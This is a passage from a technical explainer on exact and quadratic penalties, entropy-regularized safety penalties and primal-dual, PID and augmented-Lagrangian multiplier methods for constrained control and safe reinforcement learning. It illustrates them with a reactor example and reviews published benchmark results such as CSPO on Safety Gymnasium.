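The same argument works for many variables and limits. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013) state the conditions in full in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*. The problem must be convex and have an optimum, and there must be multipliers for which the unconstrained optimum of the Lagrangian has the same value as the constrained optimum (a property called strong duality). Under these conditions, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions if the weight on the summed violations is greater than the largest multiplier.

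If the weight equals the largest multiplier, the penalized problem is guaranteed to have the same optimal value as the constrained problem, but not necessarily the same solutions. Suppose profit equals the load x and the ceiling on x is 3, so that the multiplier is 1. With a weight of 1, the penalty for any load above 3 exactly cancels the extra profit, so a solver may return a load that violates the ceiling.

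With several limits, the penalty can apply to only the largest violation instead of the sum of violations. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, give the general rule that the weight must exceed the dual norm of the multipliers. The dual norm is the largest multiplier for a penalty on the sum, and the sum of the multipliers for a penalty on the largest violation. Two limits with multipliers of 4 and 1 therefore need a weight above 4 in the first case and above 5 in the second.

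### Why a weight that worked can stop working

The threshold depends on the whole problem, so changing any part of the problem can change it. Suppose the price of the product doubles and profit becomes 20x − 2x². The best permitted load is still 3, but profit at that load now rises by 8 per unit, so the threshold is 8. A weight of 5, which previously held the load exactly at the limit, now gives a load of 3.75.

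The solver converges as usual, and its penalized score of 43.1 is higher than the 42 it would get at the ceiling, so the fault is visible only in the load.

Tightening the limit has a similar effect. With the original profit and a ceiling of 2, the multiplier is 6, so the same weight of 5 gives a load of 2.5. An operator who lowers the ceiling by a full unit for extra safety reduces the load by only half a unit.

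An MPC controller solves a new optimization problem at every step because the plant is in a new state. Jerez and colleagues point out that the weight must therefore exceed the largest multiplier over all states from which the limits can be met. Engineers do not usually know this number in advance and tune the weight. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) gives a method for calculating a sufficient weight by solving a sequence of linear programs. Wu and Braatz consider this method complicated, partly because the engineer must first specify a bounded region for the plant's state, and recommend tuning instead.

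### Soft limits and the stability of the loop

A large weight reproduces the hard limit, but imposing the limit directly can leave the problem with no solution, as the previous section explained. It can also make the controller unstable. De Oliveira and Biegler (1994) showed in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control* that an active hard limit on an output can add feedback terms to the controller. For some combinations of active limits, these terms make the loop unstable regardless of tuning.

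De Oliveira and Biegler then compared quadratic penalties, l1 penalties and penalties on the largest violation. The resulting control laws were very similar, so engineers could apply their usual tuning rules to all of them. With the exact penalty, the controller had the same stability characteristics as it did without limits, and they judged this penalty well suited to soft limits in general, even with nonlinear models.

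The algebra suggests why. While a limit is violated, an l1 penalty adds a constant to the slope of the objective. This shifts the controller's move by a fixed amount but does not change how strongly it reacts to a new measurement. A quadratic penalty does change that reaction, because it changes the curvature of the objective.

Wu and Braatz rewrite the l1 problem so that the solver finds the multipliers directly, each of which must lie between zero and the weight. The weight is thus the most the controller will let the objective worsen for each unit of violation it avoids. In the reactor with ρ = 3, the load rises to 3.5, where one more unit is worth exactly 3. When an output first moves the wrong way and holding its limit would take ever larger control moves, a controller with a soft limit allows a violation once the multiplier reaches the weight, which happens later if the weight is higher.

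The right amount of softening is usually found by trial and error, according to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*. For plants whose output first moves in the wrong direction, *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* (Hovd and Braatz, 2004) reports much better performance when the weights vary over the prediction horizon and the penalty applies to the worst violation.

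Wu and Braatz also apply penalties to valve limits, which no controller can physically exceed. With a single weight for all limits, the solver could meet a soft temperature limit by planning to open a valve past 100%. They avoid this by giving each limit its own weight, with higher weights for the valves.

### Combining linear and quadratic terms

Many controllers use both shapes at once. Jerez and colleagues penalize each slack variable δ with

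$$\sigma_1 \delta + \sigma_2 \delta^2$$

The linear term makes the penalty exact if σ₁ is large enough. The quadratic term isn't needed for exactness, but the guarantee of numerical stability on simple, low-precision chips depends on it.

A quadratic term also favors several small violations over one large one. A linear penalty is the same for one violation of 6 degrees as for six violations of 1 degree, while the squared violations sum to 36 and 6. The quadratic term also limits the violation when the linear weight is too low. In the reactor, a linear weight of 3 alone leaves a violation of 0.5, and a quadratic penalty with w = 10 alone leaves 0.33. Together they leave 0.083, because the linear term offsets 3 of the 4 units of slope and the quadratic term has to offset only the remaining one.

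### What an oversized weight does

An exact penalty keeps the correct optimum even when its weight is far above the threshold, but a large weight makes that optimum harder to find for solvers and learning systems, which have to approach it in small steps.

The simplest method repeatedly changes the load by a step size times the slope of the objective. Without a penalty, a step size of 0.5 takes the reactor to its profit peak at 5 in a single step. With a quadratic penalty of w = 100, the slope changes so quickly above the ceiling that any step size over about 0.02 makes the load keep overshooting and never settle. But with a step size that small, each step below the ceiling covers less than 4% of the distance to the peak.

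The l1 penalty has a kink at the ceiling instead. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 5, a load just over the ceiling falls back to 2.99. With a weight of 100, it falls to 2.04 and takes about 20 steps to climb back before falling again. An engineer can remove the kink by introducing a slack variable, as Wu and Braatz do, and solving the resulting smooth problem, but there is no such convenient solver for a neural network trained on noisy samples.

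### A finite penalty for failure

The simplest penalty in reinforcement learning subtracts a fixed number p from the reward whenever the system fails. Practitioners long treated this penalty as a heuristic. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some finite p is enough to enforce the safety constraints.

Failure is unavoidable once a system is outside the viability kernel. If that failure always occurs within some maximum number of steps T, the present state and action determine the next state with certainty, and rewards are bounded and discounted, then there is a threshold p* for the penalty p. For every p above p*, all optimal controllers that start inside the kernel avoid failure forever and collect as much reward as any controller that never fails.

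The proof compares the two sides of the kernel's edge. A system that leaves the kernel can collect some reward before it fails, but no more than a fixed amount, and the penalty arrives after at most T steps. If R is the highest reward per step available outside the kernel, the value of being there is at most

$$R \, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{1 - \gamma} - p \, \gamma^{T}$$

The value of a state outside the kernel falls without limit as the penalty weight p grows. Inside the kernel, a safe controller never incurs the penalty, so its value does not depend on p. For a large enough p, every action that leaves the kernel is therefore worse than every action that stays in it.

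The factor γ^T can make the threshold very large. Suppose staying safe gives no reward, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 immediately but causes failure T steps later. The penalty deters this action only if p is above 1/γ^T. With a discount factor of 0.9, p must exceed 2.9 for a failure 10 steps away and 194 for one 50 steps away. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the second figure to 1.7. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalizing the earliest event that makes failure certain. For the tank in the previous section, this would be the moment when the level is rising too fast to stop, some minutes before the overflow.

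The threshold also depends on the reward, as it did for the reactor. Massiani and colleagues simulated the same satellite, which had to stay between the same two orbital radii, with three different reward functions. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive penalty was enough. A reward for being near the target radius at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could earn it while already on its way to failure. A reward function that discouraged high speeds and thruster use required a penalty of 136.

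Several of the assumptions are restrictive. In many smooth models, a system just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, so no maximum T exists. The proof also treats each state's value as independent of the others, but when a neural network lowers its estimate for one state, its estimates for similar states change too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for such networks.

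The theorem also covers only a limit of zero risk. When the reactor's load may exceed 3 in 10% of runs, the best policy mixes loads of 3 and 5. If each run over the ceiling instead incurs a penalty p, a load of 3 earns 21 and a load of 5 earns 25 − p. The optimal policy then always overheats the reactor if p is below 4 and never does if p is above 4. At exactly 4, all mixtures of the two loads are equally good, including the one that overheats the reactor every time, so no value of p singles out the policy with 10% risk.

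### Policies that keep some randomness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward the policy for remaining random, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. They add to the objective the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty is exact when the objective includes this term.

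Two actions are enough to see it. Suppose the unsafe action pays 1 more than the safe one before a penalty of p, and the temperature is a. The optimal policy chooses the unsafe action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(p-1)/a}}$$

Without the entropy term, any p above 1 would eliminate the unsafe action. With a temperature of 1, the policy still chooses it 1.8% of the time at p = 5 and 0.012% of the time at p = 10. The probability shrinks as p grows but never reaches zero. At p = 5, a system that makes 100 such decisions has an 84% chance of taking at least one unsafe action.

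The penalty also has to grow with the temperature. At p = 5, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the unsafe action from 1.8% to 12%. Keeping that probability at 0.1% requires a penalty of 7.9 at temperature 1 and 14.8 at temperature 2. A penalty tuned at one temperature can therefore fail at another, just as a weight tuned for one profit function failed when the price doubled.

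With the entropy term, a finite penalty can guarantee safety only approximately. For any δ > 0, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that would leave the viability kernel below δ. The policy's most likely action in each state is then safe, so a developer can train with the entropy term and deploy a controller that always takes that action. The agent will still sometimes fail during training.

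The entropy term also tends to keep the policy away from limits, because fewer actions are safe near a limit and the policy has less room to be random there. Massiani and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot without disturbances, then added noise to the controllers' actions. The controllers trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise. They also collected less reward, and at high temperatures the robot sometimes learned to stand still.

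### Penalizing the excess over a cost limit

A CMDP limits the expected cost, and a penalty can apply to the amount by which a policy exceeds that limit, in place of a charge for each failure. This solves the problem of the reactor with 10% risk. If q is the probability of a load of 5, the objective becomes

$$21 + 4q - \kappa \max(0, \, q - 0.1)$$

For every weight κ above 4, the best q is exactly 0.1.

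Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a training algorithm, P3O, on this penalty. At each update, P3O estimates how a change in the policy would affect the reward and the cost, and reduces the estimated reward by κ times any predicted excess over each cost limit. It keeps the new policy close to the old one because the estimates come from runs of the old policy. Zhang and colleagues describe P3O as the first use of an exact penalty in this kind of constrained training.

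Their theorem is the usual one, that the solutions coincide if κ is at least the largest multiplier, and Belouadah and colleagues repeat it. But κ must be strictly greater, as the example with profit x showed. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum is an optimum of the Lagrangian. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions guarantee this for a convex problem, but not when the variables are the parameters of a neural network.

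A second theorem shows a drawback of choosing a huge κ. The estimates are slightly wrong because the new policy visits different states from the old one, and the bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues tried raising κ gradually up to a maximum. They also tried rescaling the estimated effects of actions on reward and cost to a standard spread, and found that one fixed κ then gave good results on different tasks. Rescaling removes the effect of doubling the reward but not that of tightening the limit, which changes the multiplier itself.

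One task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving around a circle but required it to stay in a narrower safe region. P3O earned a reward of 254 with an average cost of 46, under the limit of 50. A method with an adapting multiplier earned 190 at a cost of 28, so it gave up reward that the limit allowed. In a second task, P3O again earned the most reward, but its average cost of 0.51 slightly exceeded the limit of 0.5. These results are averages over five training runs per method.

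Like any l1 penalty, P3O's has no effect until the policy exceeds the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this abrupt start makes training unstable near the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, keeps the linear charge above the limit and adds a small bonus below it. If y is the excess over the limit, negative when the policy is inside it, the penalty for negative y is

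$$\alpha \left( e^{y/\alpha} - 1 \right)$$

This joins the linear part smoothly at zero. The bonus cannot exceed α, so the policy gains little by moving far inside the limit.

With the smooth join, a weight above the largest multiplier can move the optimum. In the reactor example, a weight of 5 with α = 1 lowers the best load from 3 to about 2.85, and profit falls from 21 to about 20.4. Only a weight of exactly 4 gives a load of 3. This contradicts Hazra and colleagues' statement that any weight of at least the largest multiplier preserves the constrained optimum. Their error bound does include a term for the shape of the penalty that grows with the weight. A designer may still accept the lower profit, since an error that leaves the policy inside the limit is usually less harmful than one that takes it outside.

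Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, also use a quadratic penalty. Their agent has to explore its environment as evenly as possible within a safety limit. They prove that the final policy is nearly optimal and nearly meets the limit, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average over training. The weight has to grow in inverse proportion to the accepted violation, as it does for the reactor, where a violation of 0.01 requires w = 398. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of trial runs in the bound by about 64, although Wolf and colleagues expect that fewer are needed in practice.

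In their grid-world test, training took about 2,200 epochs at a weight of 0.005 and 10,000 at a weight of 100. Once the weight was large enough for the policy to meet the limit, raising it further mainly slowed training and hardly changed the final policy. They also compared the fixed penalty with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight during training. Over the last 1,000 epochs, the violation stayed within 0.01 at 92% of the saved checkpoints with the fixed penalty and at 51% with the primal-dual method. The primal-dual figure was lower because that method's policies kept crossing back and forth over the limit.

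### Penalties or constraints in deep learning

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning relies too much on fixed penalties. They criticize the weighted sum, the third formula in the reactor table, but explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. If a requirement is non-negotiable, they write, developers should state it as a constraint and use a method designed for constraints.

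Part of their case is that when a problem isn't convex, there may be no weight for which the weighted sum has the right optimum. Their example minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. But the weighted sum cos x + c sin x always has its minimum at an end of the range. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit. For c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit and the objective has its worst possible value.

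A penalty applied only to violations does recover π/6, but this example also shows why the threshold theorem needs convexity. The multiplier is 0.58, so a weight of 1 would be enough if the problem were convex. At that weight, however, the penalized objective is 0.87 at π/6 and only 0.5 at π/2, where the limit is violated. The weight has to exceed 1.73 before π/6 becomes the best point overall. An engineer who knows the multiplier can therefore still choose too low a weight in a non-convex problem.

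Ramirez and colleagues also object to the amount of tuning that fixed weights require. A weight sets the tradeoff between the objective and the constrained quantity, but developers can't tell in advance what level of that quantity it will produce. In one test, finding the right weight for training a network with half of its parameters removed took seven complete training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and none of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude came within a percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adapts the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 settings on the same grid. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. The comparison is slightly unfair to fixed weights,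 since Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked.

Their last objection concerns accountability. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe answers could end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, without anyone having decided to allow this.

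The main argument for a fixed penalty is that it is simple and often works. It needs no new training code, and moderate tuning may give an acceptable result. Ramirez and colleagues concede these points, and agree that a penalty is the better choice for a preference or for a quantity without a clear threshold. They also acknowledge that constrained methods can oscillate or diverge and may need settings of their own. For example, the fixed penalty was the steadier method in the results of Wolf and colleagues. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm and found useful policies that met their limits.

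Much of the disagreement disappears if the penalty applies only to violations. The formula for such a penalty still includes the value of the limit, so a developer cannot drop the requirement without changing the formula. In a convex problem, every weight above a certain threshold gives the same answer, but the developer still has to find a weight above that threshold, which is unknown and changes with the reward. Neither approach ensures that a limit met on the training data will hold on new data.

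## Adjusting the weight during the run with Lagrange multipliers

Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, during the run instead of fixing it in advance. They alternate between improving the policy at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier, raising it if the policy violates the limit and lowering it if the policy satisfies it with a margin. The developer no longer has to guess the weight, but the weight is wrong for much of the run, and the policy can violate the limit in the meantime.

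### Dual ascent on the reactor

At a given multiplier λ, the reactor's objective is 10x − x² − λ(x − 3), which is highest at a load of x = (10 − λ)/2. Dual ascent then changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(x - 3)\big)$$

Here η is the step size. The multiplier cannot go below zero, because a negative one would pay the reactor for exceeding its ceiling.

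With a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 1, the first load is 5, which is 2 over the ceiling. The multiplier therefore rises to 2, and the next load is 4. Each further round halves the excess, so the load approaches 3 but violates the limit at every finite step. Other step sizes give very different runs:

| Step size | Load in the first five rounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3.5, 3.25, 3.125 | Approaches 3 from above |
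| 2 | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Stays at 3 |
| 3 | 5, 2, 3.5, 2.75, 3.125 | Oscillates and settles at 3 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 | Oscillates forever |
| 5 | 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 | Oscillates forever |

Each update scales the multiplier's distance from 4 by 1 − η/2, where η is the step size. At a step size of 5, this factor is −1.5, so the error would grow without bound if the multiplier had no floor at zero.

The stable range of step sizes also depends on the constraint's units. If the engineer states the ceiling in degrees rather than units of load, and each unit of load adds 20 degrees, the step size has to be below 0.01 instead of below 4.

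Small steps are stable, but they prolong the violation. A multiplier that starts at 0 can reach 4 only by adding up violations, each multiplied by the step size η, so the total excess over the run is 4/η. With a step size of 1, the excesses are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which sum to 4. Halving the step size would double that total, while keeping it at 1 and starting the multiplier at 3 would reduce the total to 1.

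### A policy that responds slowly

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy takes only a few gradient steps, based on noisy estimates, before the multiplier changes again. Suppose the load moves 20% of the way toward its best value in each round, with the step size still at 1. The multiplier passes its correct value of 4 in the third round, when the load is still 4.04, and keeps rising while the load is above the ceiling of 3. It peaks in the sixth round at 7.1, which is far too high, so the load falls to 2.34 before it recovers and crosses the ceiling again in round 16.

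The cause is easier to see if both quantities change continuously, the load at a rate set by a and the multiplier at a rate set by b:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,(10 - 2x - \lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(x - 3)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the equation of a damped spring:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 2a\,\frac{dx}{dt} + ab\,(x - 3) = 0$$

The load oscillates whenever b is greater than a, because the multiplier then changes too fast for the policy to keep up. In the example, a is 0.1 and b is 1. Reducing the multiplier's step size to about 0.1 would stop the oscillation, but the total excess would grow from 4 to 40.

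Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which implies that training may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### The multiplier as an integral controller

A multiplier that adds up past violations is an integral controller, the "I" in the PID controllers that run most chemical plants. Stooke and colleagues use this comparison to redesign the multiplier's update, treating the cost limit as the setpoint, the measured cost as the sensor reading, and the multiplier as the valve.

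Integral control has the advantage of leaving no permanent error, because the multiplier stops changing only when the measured cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the policy is within the limit. If the multiplier were proportional to the present violation, with a gain of β, the reactor would settle at a violation of 4/(2 + β), the same as with a quadratic penalty of weight β.

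The main fault of this method is that the multiplier lags behind the violation. When they oscillate, the multiplier peaks as the violation ends, a quarter of a cycle after the violation peaked. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the same fault hysteresis and add that the usual multiplier gives no warning when a policy that still satisfies the constraint approaches the limit.

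Integral control in process plants is also prone to a fault called windup. If a valve is already fully open and the error persists, the integral keeps growing, and it must shrink again before the valve starts to close. The multiplier has a similar problem if its integral can become negative. With a ceiling of 3, ten rounds at a load of 0 would bring the sum to −30, and a later load of 5 could then violate the ceiling for 15 rounds before the multiplier rose above zero. Preventing the integral from falling below zero avoids this delay.

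### Adding proportional and derivative terms

The update of Stooke and colleagues combines these remedies. With J_c(π_k) as the cost return of the policy in round k, and d as the cost limit, it computes

$$\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Ordinary dual ascent sets K_P and K_D to zero. The proportional term keeps the multiplier high while the violation is large and lowers it as the violation shrinks. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit. It is zero when cost is decreasing, so it doesn't slow a recovery.

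The table shows the slow reactor with an integral gain of 1, first alone and then with a proportional gain of 4.

| Round | Multiplier (integral only) | Load | Multiplier (with proportional term) | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.80 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.46 | 7 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 5.26 | 4.04 | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 7.10 | 2.84 | 4.19 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.27 | 2.34 | 4.01 | 3.00 |

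With the proportional term, the slow reactor follows the same loads as the reactor that responded at once. The integral still has to accumulate 4 units of violation, but it no longer rises to 7.1, so the reactor no longer has to run below the limit to remove the surplus.

Achiam recounts that this work began when a benchmark called Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO, an earlier algorithm he had helped develop, and led the researchers to try a small change to the simple Lagrangian method. On four Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting, and scored each run by its total excess cost over training. Adding a proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1.

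Without a proportional term, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but the robots then earned less reward. The multiplier reacted so strongly to noise in the cost estimates that it jumped between its extremes, and the policy had little chance to learn the task. In another test, the derivative term removed the first overshoot.

The gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the correct multiplier is too, and all the gains must increase tenfold to produce the same run. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Their training curves then hardly changed when they multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.1 to 10.

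Later researchers extended the control analogy. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the policy update as a black box that takes a multiplier and returns a new policy, and assumes only that a higher multiplier reduces the violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The classical and PID updates are special cases of this method. Its developers have tested it only in simulation.

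*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning.

### An upper bound on the multiplier

Many implementations also cap the multiplier, because during a long violation it can grow so large that it is slow to come back down. But a cap below the correct multiplier turns a hard limit into a soft one, as does an absolute-value penalty whose weight is too low.

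*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap on the multiplier by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest one up to which the mean return stays above 75% of the unpenalized return. The resulting caps range from 1 to 30 across five environments. This rule protects the reward but does not ensure that the cap is high enough to enforce the limit. In training, however, the average multiplier peaked at only 25% to 46% of the cap.

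### The augmented Lagrangian

A quadratic penalty alone needs an infinite weight to enforce a limit exactly. The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from work by Hestenes and by Powell in 1969, adds a multiplier to the penalty and thereby avoids this. With g as the violation (negative inside the limit) and ρ as the penalty weight, it maximizes

$$f(x) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max(0,\; \lambda + \rho\, g(x))^2 - \lambda^2\Big)$$

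and then updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + ρg).

In the reactor, the multiplier offsets part of the slope of 4 at the ceiling, as the linear term of a combined penalty does, so the violation is

$$v = \frac{4 - \lambda}{2 + \rho}$$

With ρ = 10 and λ = 0, the first violation is 0.33, the same as for a quadratic penalty of that weight. The multiplier then rises by 10 × 0.33 to 3.33, which reduces the next violation to 0.056. The third is 0.0093. A plain quadratic penalty would need a weight of about 430 to make the violation that small. Here ρ stays at 10, because the multiplier enforces more of the constraint after each update. In this example, the method converges for every positive ρ if the optimizer finds the best load in each round, and a larger ρ only makes it converge faster.

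The total penalty per unit of violation is λ + ρg, which combines accumulated and present violation much as a PI controller does. Stooke and colleagues note that the quadratic term has a similar damping effect to their proportional term. But the augmented Lagrangian's penalty changes as the load moves during an update, whereas a PI controller fixes the multiplier until the next measurement. The penalty also begins before the load reaches the limit, starting at a load of 2.6 when λ = 4 and ρ = 10.

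Deep reinforcement learning complicates this because the optimizer never finds the exact best policy. Belouadah and colleagues point out that ρ controls both the correction to the policy and the growth of the multiplier. With noisy estimates, a value that works for one can make the other oscillate, so ρ often needs tuning for each task. Implementations may also increase ρ during training. *PIGDreamer* (2025), for example, uses a penalty term that never decreases.

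### CSPO and the distance to the limit

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to correct violations immediately while the multiplier catches up. Its correction depends on how strongly the policy's parameters θ affect the cost. If g is the current violation and ∇g its gradient with respect to θ, the smallest parameter change that removes the violation, to a first approximation, is

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

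Its length is g/‖∇g‖. The same violation therefore calls for a short step where cost changes steeply and a long step where it changes slowly. CSPO aims to remove a fraction α of the violation, and adds to the quantity it minimizes the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0, g)^2}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. In the policy's gradient, this penalty has the same effect as raising the multiplier from λ to an effective multiplier of

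$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

With the scaling, the correction pushes equally hard on the reactor's load whether the constraint is measured in units of load or in degrees. At a load of 5, the violation is 2 units of load with a gradient of 1, or 40 degrees with a gradient of 20. With α = 0.5, the correction to the multiplier is 1 per unit of load in the first case and 0.05 per degree in the second. Multiplying each correction by its gradient gives a push of 1 in both cases. Without the scaling, the push would be 400 times stronger when the constraint is measured in degrees. The ordinary multiplier λ still follows dual ascent, so its step size still depends on the units.

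CSPO computes the scaling factor once per round and holds it fixed while updating the policy. It also clips and smooths the factor because gradient estimates are noisy.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. The penalty and its slope are both zero wherever the policy meets the limit, so the correction does not change the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions there. But this result applies to the problem with the limit imposed, and the run reaches those solutions only if λ reaches its correct value. If λ stayed at zero, the correction with α = 1 would leave the reactor at a load of 4.33. In a non-convex problem, a point that satisfies the conditions may also be far from the best policy.

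Their single-step guarantee is also limited, because the correction is sure to reduce a violation only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward may outweigh the correction, and the policy depends on λ to remove the remaining violation.

### CSPO on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark of simulated robots that *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) introduced. Five tasks reward a robot for moving forward and penalize it for excessive speed. The other four reward it for reaching goals and penalize it for entering unsafe regions. Every task had a cost limit of 25, and they trained each method five times with different random seeds. The final score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, over the last 100 of 500 epochs.

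The 11 comparison methods included CPPO-PID, the method of Stooke and colleagues, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds dual ascent to PPO, a standard training algorithm that keeps each policy update small. The table gives final costs and the average number of epochs each method took to end a violation.

| Task | Cost: PPO-Lagrangian | Cost: CPPO-PID | Cost: CSPO | Epochs: PPO-Lagrangian | Epochs: CPPO-PID | Epochs: CSPO |
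|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 23.4 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
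| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit of 25 on four of the nine tasks (Humanoid, Swimmer, CarButton and CarGoal), but its whole 95% confidence interval was above the limit only on Swimmer. Integral control is designed to hold the cost at the limit, so results slightly over 25 are about as likely as those slightly under it. CPPO-PID was also above the limit on four tasks, and CSPO on none.

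On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the highest return of any method that met the limit. HalfCheetah was an exception among the movement tasks. CSPO earned 2,008 there, while CPPO-PID earned 2,798 within the limit and another method, FOCOPS, earned 2,871.

The settings may have favored CSPO somewhat. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the movement tasks and 0.3 for navigation, while PPO-Lagrangian had the same initial multiplier and learning rate throughout. When they instead set α automatically, in proportion to the violation, costs stayed similarly close to the limit but the reward did not consistently improve.

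Final costs reveal little about violations along the way, so Belouadah and colleagues define three recovery measures:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with a cost above the limit, after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to its end.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. APPO, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, recovered faster than CSPO on three of them (Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah). By design, CSPO recovered more slowly where the cost gradient was steep. On Humanoid, it took 6.2 epochs in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones.

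Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. CSPO averaged fewer violations per run than PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal (66 against 112), but more on PointButton (104 against 83) and about the same number on Ant.

Time to safety does not distinguish a cost of 26 from a cost of 100, unlike the total excess that Stooke and colleagues used. Reward preservation is a ratio, so it means little when returns are close to zero. On CarButton, where CSPO's return was only 0.7, its reward preservation was 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347.

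### How much the settings matter

Primal-dual methods replace the penalty weight with at least two other settings, the multiplier's initial value and its step size. Results are sensitive to both, according to *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for OmniSafe, the software library used in the CSPO experiments. Large values can reduce the reward and small ones can lead to violations, as Belouadah and colleagues found with PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO reached similar final results for initial multipliers from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it also stayed too cautious and earned less reward.

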